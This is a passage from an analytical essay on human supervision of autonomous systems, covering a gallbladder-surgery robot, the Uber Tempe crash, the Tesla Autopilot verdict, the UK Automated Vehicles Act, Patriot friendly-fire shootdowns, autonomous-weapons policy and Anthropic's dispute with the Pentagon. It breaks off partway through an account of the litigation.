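In 2025 a team led by Axel Krieger at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot, SRT-H, could perform a longer sequence of tasks. The robot learned from videos of surgeons removing gallbladders from dead pigs, with captions describing each task. Iversen (2025), in *Robot autonomously performs gallbladder surgery using AI trained on surgical videos*, reports that it then performed a key portion of the operation. Its 17 tasks included identifying the ducts, placing clips on them and cutting.

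Kim, Chen and Hansen explain in *SRT-H* that the robot system of that name has two layers. The upper layer plans in words and issues an instruction for the next task, which the lower layer turns into movement. If the lower layer makes a mistake, such as missing the duct with a clip, the upper layer can issue a correction. The researchers call this "step-level autonomy".

The robot succeeded on all eight gallbladders. The researchers say it did so without human intervention, though *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* says it worked "with only routine help from humans". It was slower than a human surgeon, according to Electronics360, but the results were comparable.

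Eight successes are impressive but can't establish that the robot is safe. A robot that failed 30% of the time would still have nearly a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. GDN Online also reports that the organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with the patient's breathing. Krieger compared the system to a self-driving vehicle that can handle any road in any condition, which describes his goal better than it describes this experiment.

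### What a supervising surgeon could see and stop

Having the plan in words is useful for supervision. If the system showed each instruction before acting on it, a surgeon could read "cut the duct", look at the video and refuse. She would be a human in the loop for each of the 17 tasks.

But she would not be approving the movement itself. The instruction may be right and the scissors may still close on the wrong structure, in which case she has to notice and react. If the instrument moves at ten millimetres a second and she needs half a second to press the stop button, it travels five millimetres in that time. That is about the width of the main bile duct, the structure she most needs to protect.

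It would be better if the robot stopped before every cut, with the blades in position but still open. The surgeon could then check that the clips are secure, see what lies between the blades, and approve the cut. This would add perhaps a few minutes to the operation, and it would give her a real decision at the moments that matter most without asking her to approve thousands of harmless movements.

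Her ability to decide well could still fade. Bauer argues that the human capacity to override a system is invisible in the system's output and "decays precisely when the system is good". Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the argument is theoretical and about expert services in general, but it seems to apply to surgery too. A surgeon who has watched 200 successful operations may have to take over in the 201st, when the patient is bleeding and she hasn't removed a gallbladder by hand for a year. Drivers of partly automated cars face a similar problem, with much less time to react. Hospitals could require her to keep performing some operations herself, even if the robot would do them slightly better.

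### Consent and liability

The law of consent generally requires a surgeon to explain the operation, its main risks and the alternatives. It assumes that she, or someone she directs, will perform the operation. That assumption still holds when she moves a robot's arms from a console. If the robot cuts by itself, a patient would presumably want to know that, who will be watching, and how often that person has had to step in. A consent form that mentions only "robotic assistance" would give him very little of this information.

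Negligence law rests on a similar assumption. A court usually asks whether the surgeon showed the skill and care of a reasonably competent colleague, which makes sense when she controls every movement. If an autonomous robot cuts the wrong duct, the court would have to ask instead whether a competent supervisor could have foreseen the mistake and stopped it. If nobody could have reacted within the half second available, she was not careless during the operation, though she may have been careless in choosing the robot for a difficult patient. Holding her responsible for the cut simply because she was in charge would make her the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described.

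The patient may then have a claim against the manufacturer, but he has to show that the robot was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, should make this easier. Bauer explains that the directive requires disclosure of evidence and lets courts presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

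The manufacturer would probably also argue that the surgeon should have pressed the button. To settle that, a court would need a recording of what her screen showed, when the robot began the movement and when she reacted. Hospitals that buy such robots should insist on access to these recordings, because otherwise the manufacturer may hold the only evidence of whether the surgeon had time to intervene.

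## Automated driving: the human who must take over

The person supervising an automated car has to notice a danger and take over while the car is moving. At 45 mph, the car can't stop and wait for her approval, as a surgical robot could before each cut. She also can't make her decisions in advance, as a diabetic does when choosing a pump's settings, because nobody knows beforehand where a pedestrian will step into the road.

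Uber relied on this kind of supervision when it tested self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking down towards her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

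### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving software. At 9:58 that evening it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling just under the 45 mph speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Investigators found that the street lights were bright enough for the operator to have seen her.

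| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Probably little, because the car was finishing a curve and even attentive drivers seldom look so far to the side there |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | Classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and predicted that she would stay where she was | Probably little |
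| 3.9 | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car would | See her as the road straightened, about 74 metres before the point of impact, and stop in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds |
| 3.8 to 2.5 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object", then changed to "bicycle" | Still brake and stop |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Brake or steer, at least to reduce the force of the impact |
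| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back braking for one second | The same, with even less time |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Nothing useful |

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked afterwards. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

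The software tracked the pedestrian until the crash but never recognised her as one. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. Its designers had also not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

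Uber added the one-second delay deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When only very hard braking could prevent a collision, the software waited while it checked the danger or the operator took over. It did not alert her that it was waiting. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. After the delay, the software would not brake hard if doing so could only make the collision less severe rather than prevent it.

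The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the experimental software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car had no way to choose between conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the factory system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British test with a dummy, a standard XC90 also either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

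An ordinary XC90 has automatic emergency braking in case the driver fails to act. Uber's version relied on the driver to take over if the software failed, and had no backup if she didn't.

The operator's most important decisions came well before those six seconds. Before setting off, she had placed her phone at the bottom of the centre console, where it streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. On the same stretch of road, 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's route, but the tablet's records show no such activity. The car stood still in traffic for 7.5 minutes of the trip, so she had plenty of chances to put the phone away.

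### Why attention fades

The NTSB treats the Uber operator's distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, usually because it seldom fails. It says research consistently finds that humans are very poor at this kind of monitoring. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and each time she looked away without incident, she had a little more reason to think she could do it again.

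Trust can form much faster than that. In *Do you trust me?*, participants sat behind the wheel while an experimenter in the back seat simulated the automation. After a couple of hours on public roads, most participants did not intervene when the car made a sudden manoeuvre to avoid a hazard. The researchers inferred trust from this inaction, though not intervening may have been sensible because the car was already responding. But they also cite earlier work in which people who trusted automation more took longer to take over.

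To take over, a driver has to notice the danger, understand that the car will not deal with it, and act. The Tempe operator failed to notice. An experiment on a test track suggests that keeping your eyes on the road is not enough to make you safe.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers also tried explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking straight at it.

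These drivers had seen the object, but apparently expected the car to handle it. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, presented the same counts for Volvo Cars. A supervisor can have her hands on the wheel and her eyes on the danger and still not realise that she must act. The share might be lower on ordinary roads, because people on a test track may assume they will be kept safe. The finding is still a serious problem for any rule that measures supervision by where a driver is looking.

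Drivers can also fail when they need to act. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 drivers used a car whose automated steering reached its limits in a bend. All of them entered the oncoming lane. They took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds to steer, partly because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel. In another test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 of the 32 failed to override it by pressing the accelerator, although half the group had received information like that in a real manual.

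### How far the car travels

Suppose Daniel's car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 mph, or 31.3 metres a second, and its software misses a stationary lorry. He takes 1.5 seconds to look up from a message, one second to realise that the car isn't going to brake, and half a second to move his foot to the pedal. The car travels 94 metres in those three seconds. If it then slows by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 61 metres to stop:

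stopping distance = speed × takeover time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 31.3 × 3 + 31.3² ÷ 16 ≈ 155 metres

If Daniel had been driving and had reacted in one second, he would have needed about 92 metres to stop. He travelled the extra 63 metres while noticing and understanding the situation, so better brakes would not remove them. If the lorry comes into view 120 metres away, he can stop in time if he is driving, but not if he is supervising the car and distracted.

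In Tempe, the operator's last glance down lasted about five seconds, and the car covered roughly 100 metres during it.

### Monitoring the driver

Uber already had a camera pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company knew that operators were tempted to look at their phones, because between April 2017 and February 2018 it had identified 18 who broke its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

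About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. A new tablet had simplified that person's main job, which was taking notes. But someone in the passenger seat would also have seen the road, and would probably have objected to the driver watching a television show.

After the crash, Uber went back to using two operators and installed cameras that alerted the driver and informed a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The cameras would very likely have caught the Tempe operator, who looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash, but they would not have helped the test-track drivers who were looking at the object they hit.

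The *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* notes that drivers of partly automated cars often misunderstand what the system can do or lose track of which mode it is in. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at the road, but not that he wrongly believes the car will stop for lorries.

Another approach is to return the driving to the human and have the computer supervise. A team that included de Winter at Delft University of Technology started from the view that humans are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In a simulator study with 91 participants, they tested arrangements in which the computer takes control only if an eye tracker shows that the driver is distracted. They suggested not announcing when this backup is active, so that drivers do not come to rely on it. Drivers would lose much of the convenience they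 pay for, but supervision would no longer depend on a person who can get bored.

### The moral crumple zone

Prosecutors charged the Tempe operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. They brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" seems to describe this outcome well. It refers to a human who absorbs the blame for a system that she barely controls. Elish developed the idea partly from the accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and on Air France flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the people at the controls. In Tempe, the woman who pleaded guilty had not made the design and staffing choices that preceded the crash. Uber had designed the software that misclassified the pedestrian, held back the software's braking, disabled the Volvo's emergency brake and removed the second operator.

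The Uber operator had more control than "barely controls" suggests, because she could have taken over at any moment by braking, steering or pressing a knob. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone at the wheel. Her main task was to watch the road, and she had agreed to do it, while the people crossing the road had not agreed to any risk. Her agreement seems to mean little unless she is answerable for looking away.

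This is convincing about her own conduct, but it doesn't settle whether Uber was also at fault. The NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been attentive. The Volvo's own automatic braking would probably have done the same if Uber had left it on. Either change might have saved the pedestrian, so the operator's fault doesn't rule out Uber's. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. By law, the agency does not assign fault, so this ranking is not a finding of blame against either of them.

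The crumple zone better describes the last 1.2 seconds. If she had been watching properly and the pedestrian had run out from behind a van at that moment, the software would still have waited a second and then sounded an alarm too late for her to do anything. Convicting her in that case would have been unjust.

### Benavides v. Tesla

Unlike a test operator, a car owner gets no training or pay for supervising the car, and he may have bought it because of its maker's claims. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury had to divide the blame between such a driver and the company.

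On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that Autopilot is a driver assistance system that needs constant supervision, and that Tesla's instructions warned drivers not to use it on roads with stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee dropped his phone during a call and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

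Tesla blamed McGee, with some reason. He had used Autopilot on the wrong kind of road and had manually accelerated well above the 45 mph limit. The plaintiffs answered that Tesla had designed the system badly because it let drivers switch it on where it was not meant to work and did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

McGee's record supports the second complaint. A driver who ignored the car's warnings received a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot until he put the car in park and then back into drive. McGee received 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. The car had therefore detected his inattention repeatedly, but he could undo the penalty in a few seconds. One of the plaintiffs' experts said that a longer ban would have prevented the crash. Tesla called this speculative, and the judge left it to the jury.

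In its pretrial opinion, the court also mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Advertising the human supervisor as a formality makes it hard for a company to argue later that everything depended on him.

The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. The jury put most of the responsibility on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists what Tesla has to pay as $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which the two share. The first two amounts are compensation for Tesla's 33% share of the losses, which implies total losses of about $129 million.

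Most of the award is therefore punitive damages, and much of the later argument concerns them. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries and that Florida law allowed no punitive damages at all. It argued that if they were allowed, the law capped them at three times the compensation awarded against Tesla, or about $128 million. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026.

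Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) supports the company and stresses that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. That finding is a good reason for McGee to bear most of the compensation. It is a weaker objection to punitive damages, which depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved, whether or not the driver behaved worse.

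In September 2026 the plaintiffs told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's marketing misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November Tesla was still asking the judges to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Tesla maintains that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect.

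### Responsible throughout, or only after a request

McGee was legally in charge of the car for the whole journey. With driver assistance, the software may steer, brake and accelerate, but the human must watch the road and remains responsible for everything the car does. The rule is clear and causes manufacturers few problems, but it requires drivers to stay constantly attentive after the software has removed most of their reasons to do so.

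The UK takes a different approach to cars that it authorises to drive themselves. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person who could take control of such a car the "user-in-charge". Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is on. For example, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the car speeds or jumps a red light while driving itself.

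*Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, an overview by the law firm SHMA, says primary responsibility passes to the "authorised self-driving entity", for example the manufacturer. Cars that travel with nobody in charge on board also need a licensed operator to oversee them.

Daniel's protection covers only the driving. He can still commit an offence by being drunk or unlicensed, because the Act does not count the driver's condition or qualifications as part of how the car drives. Net Zero Compare adds that he must be in a position to exercise control, since he may have to take over.

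The Act calls such a request a "transition demand". It gives Daniel a set time, the "transition period", to take control, and he keeps his immunity until that period ends. If he takes over and an offence then results from something the car did earlier, he is still protected unless his own driving after the handover fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver and contributed to the offence. For example, if the car strays into a bus lane just before he takes over, he would not be guilty merely because he needs a moment to leave it.

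Under this design a driver becomes responsible after a warning and some time to respond. The Tempe operator had to recognise the emergency herself, and her alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, which left her almost no time to respond. If Daniel's car gives him ten seconds at 70 mph, it travels 313 metres in that time, but it keeps driving itself while he puts down his phone and looks around.

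The design works only if the car detects that it needs help. If its software mistakes a lorry for open road, it won't demand that Daniel take over, and he may not be looking. The Act then protects him from prosecution, but it doesn't protect the people in the lorry. Their safety depends on the regulator having refused to authorise cars that make such mistakes too often, so the safety check moves from the driver to the regulator.

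The length of the transition period also matters, and the Act's definition doesn't specify a number of seconds. A period long enough for someone who has been reading may be too short for someone who has fallen asleep. The behaviour of the test-track drivers suggests that a demand should make it unmistakable that the car will stop driving, because people can look straight at a danger and still expect the car to deal with it.

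The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to pilot self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, British drivers who use driver assistance today remain responsible throughout, as McGee was.

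## Air defence and targeting: human judgment before the use of force

The crew of a Patriot battery, an American air-defence unit that shoots down missiles and aircraft, works at a screen on which a computer has already labelled whatever the radar detects. Unlike a driver supervising an automated car, the crew cannot look at the object itself to check the label. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. A human crew made the final decision to fire on the Tornado and followed its rules in doing so.

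### How a Tornado became a missile

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry.

The Patriot computer recognises hostile missiles partly by how they fly and partly by whether they answer an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe). A friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signals. It also failed to answer the challenge because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power loss that the cockpit did not display.

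The crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared that meant an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The Patriot missile struck the Tornado at almost 18,000 feet.

The Board of Inquiry found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement, but it criticised the rules and much else. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the known threat from Iraq called for much narrower criteria. The crew's instructors had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on false alarms.

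If they had held their fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But they could not know that, and waiting might have killed them if the symbol was right.

The battery was also missing its communications suite, which was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was largely cut off from its headquarters; the software did not launch the missile by itself.

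### The F/A-18 and the automatic mode

The public knows less about the second shootdown, which killed a Navy pilot whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. Its full report is secret, and the public summary does not reconstruct the crews' decisions. The AI Incident Database, which files The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) under both shootdowns, lists the Navy case as a launch that somebody approved. This listing does not show whether that person had seen anything besides the computer's label.

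A Patriot battery has two firing modes. In manual mode the computer recommends a target and an operator launches the interceptor, so a human is in the loop. In automatic mode the computer launches at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it, which puts the human on the loop. The automatic mode exists for massed attacks, when missiles may arrive faster than anyone can approve the shots.

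The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol in 2003 was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq launched few such attacks. In 30 days of war, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very reliable system will make mistakes. The Defense Science Board puts the number of possible observations in the millions. If each of 60 Patriot units had observed all of those flights, which no unit could really do, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. A failure rate of one in a million would then produce two or three such mistakes.

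The software's classifications are far less reliable for the few tracks that a crew engages than for the millions it ignores. The public summary describes eleven engagements by Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so nearly one in five was a mistake. A crew trained to trust the software had probably learned that it was almost always right, which was true across all tracks but much less true of those that called for a launch.

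Patriot did perform well against missiles. The Defense Science Board counts eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the attacking missiles did any damage. A system that fired less readily might have spared the aircraft but let a missile through.

### Checking the picture against itself

At a Patriot control station, MIT Technology Review explains, the computers' conclusions appear as icons on a screen. An operator who doubts an icon can check the track's speed and height, but those come from the same radar and computer. The Patriot crew could not look at the aeroplane itself, unlike the clinicians who checked software against knee scans and could see the ligament.

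The computer had already counted the missing IFF reply when it classified the track, so the crew could not use it as an independent check. It still seemed to them to confirm that the object was hostile, and it would have persuaded almost anyone. One broken device in the Tornado had produced both the label and its apparent confirmation.

To find the mistake, the crew needed information from another source. The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base, and it was the second of a pair. With a link to headquarters, the crew might have learned that friendly aircraft were returning that way. The Board of Inquiry thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

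Another possible check was a simpler, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery had not loaded it, and the Board listed this among the causes. Loading the code might not have saved the Tornado, since a power failure could also have stopped the aircraft from sending that reply.

The Defense Science Board says a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". American air-defence systems were supposed to share and compare their tracks, but the links for doing so were largely missing. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

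Training made the isolation worse. According to a US Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had deteriorated. Course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) say that the simulators did not train operators for false targets. An officer could therefore have faced a convincing false alarm for the first time in combat.

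The Defense Science Board recommended more operator involvement and control, and changes to software, displays and training. The changes seem more important, because the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the launch. With a further "confirm" button, they would still have seen the same symbol. Narrower criteria would have helped more. So would an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, which the commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended. If the fault was present by then, the check would probably have exposed it long before the Tornado flew back towards a Patriot battery.

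### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy classifies weapons by what they can do once activated.

| Class | What the weapon does once active | Closest Patriot mode |
|---|---|---|
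| Semi-autonomous | Engages only the targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected | Manual |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets, while an operator can step in and stop it | Automatic |
| Autonomous without such supervision | Selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator | None |

The directive bans none of these classes and does not require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review, as are supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The second exemption seems written with air defence in mind.

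"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning. Under the American reading, a commander may exercise judgment by deciding where to place a weapon, what it may attack and when to switch on the automatic mode, much as a diabetic chooses her pump's settings and leaves the individual doses to the software. This is sensible when thirty missiles are approaching and nobody could approve each launch in time.

But the quality of a decision made in advance depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. Patriot's designers prepared for heavy missile attacks, but its crews had to operate it in airspace full of friendly aircraft. A Patriot commander may learn of a bad choice only from an accident report, whereas a diabetic would see the effects of one in the next day's readings.

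The directive also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and displays that trained operators can readily understand. The 2003 crews would have done worse on these requirements than on the phrase about human judgment, because a person did judge the Tornado before the launch but lacked the means to judge it well.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023. Congress has since required the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees of any further change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws make it harder to change the directive quietly, but the Pentagon can still change it because it is the department's own policy.

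### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons usually prefer a stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced to the international debate in 2013. The group says this control requires a reasonably predictable weapon and a person who knows enough about the target and its surroundings to judge the particular attack. That person must be able to act in time, and somebody must be accountable for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still uses the phrase, most recently in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement it issued during the UN conference that November.

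The Tornado case fails this test mainly on knowledge, because nobody at the controls knew what was flying towards them. The crew could act in time, if one minute is enough, and an inquiry could establish who fired.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined "meaningful human control" more exactly, with two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the whole system, including the people in it, to respond to the relevant reasons of those who design and use it and to the relevant facts around it. The second, *tracing*, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

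The coalition wanted its batteries to destroy enemy missiles and spare its own aircraft. The Tornado was flying home on a published route, which should have stopped the launch, but nothing in the battery responded to this. Tracking therefore failed, even though a person made the decision.

The tracing condition is harder to settle. The crew could answer for the launch, but their training had done little to prepare them for a false alarm. Whoever chose the broad criteria may not have known that this battery would have to work without its communications equipment. Each of them understood part of the danger. Arguably, a commander who put the battery into service without that equipment should have understood enough to meet the condition, and would then bear much of the responsibility, but the accident summary does not identify such a person.

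Tracking does not require anyone near the trigger, which campaigners may not welcome. An automatic Patriot with narrow criteria and reliable data on friendly flights might respond to the coalition's reasons better than the crew of 2003 did. That seems right when the targets are missiles, which are fast, have no rights and can often be identified by how they fly, but it is much less convincing when the targets are people. A soldier who drops his rifle may be surrendering or reaching for a grenade, and it is hard to see what setting would distinguish the two.

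### Twenty seconds to approve a name

An advisory system should avoid much of this, because it only compiles a list and leaves the attack to people. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was male.

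Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) describes Lavender as a tool that helps identify targets, and cautions against confusing it with weapons that decide and attack by themselves. The distinction is correct, but it offers little reassurance if the report is accurate. At 20 seconds each, an officer gets through 180 names in an hour. Checking that a target is male may reveal that the software has picked a woman by mistake, but not whether a man belonged to an armed group, which is what the officer needed to establish.

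The Israeli military denied the report. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said its analysts must examine each target independently. If so, they had other sources to compare with the computer's output, which the Patriot crew lacked. The two accounts differ on whether anybody used those sources. Records of the time spent on each name, the files opened and the names rejected would do much to settle the question.

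The Patriot crew believed a missile was about to hit them, yet they had three times as long as these officers reportedly took. A name on a target list is seldom that urgent, and an officer could usually spend another hour reviewing it. A 20-second review would therefore reflect how quickly commanders wanted targets rather than a physical limit on time.

A *Financial Times* columnist, in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, points out that software of this kind can vastly increase the number of potential targets even when people make every final decision. The same reviewers then have more names to check. During the war with Iran, the US military said that humans make the final calls when it uses AI tools, according to the headline of Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Uber said much the same about its reviewers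 in Kraków. To judge either claim, one would need to know what the humans looked at before deciding.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fell out over whether a supplier may insist on any human involvement. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. In January 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

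In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate selecting and engaging targets. He supported partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them, and that the safeguards they would need don't yet exist. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

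Much of the disagreement comes from the word "lawful". American law does not generally require a person to approve each strike, and neither does Directive 3000.09. Using Claude in a fully autonomous weapon that passed the Pentagon's reviews could therefore be lawful. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out that use.

The government's main argument was that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche put it for the Justice Department, according to Fox News. The Justice Department also told a court that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it might use Claude and could disable military systems during operations. This is a serious worry, because an officer whose software might not carry out an order during a battle does not have final authority either.

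Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for the two excluded purposes. The two sides still disagreed over who should decide when the technology is ready. A contract term is also harder to change than an intention, which could change with the next secretary of defence.

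On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. They also ordered federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic read the formal letter it received on 4 March more narrowly. Amodei writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the letter covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

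Anthropic sued in two courts over two designations and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that she called the Pentagon's decision "illegal and baseless" and would not let it use national security as an excuse to punish critics. The government had argued that it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's opinions.

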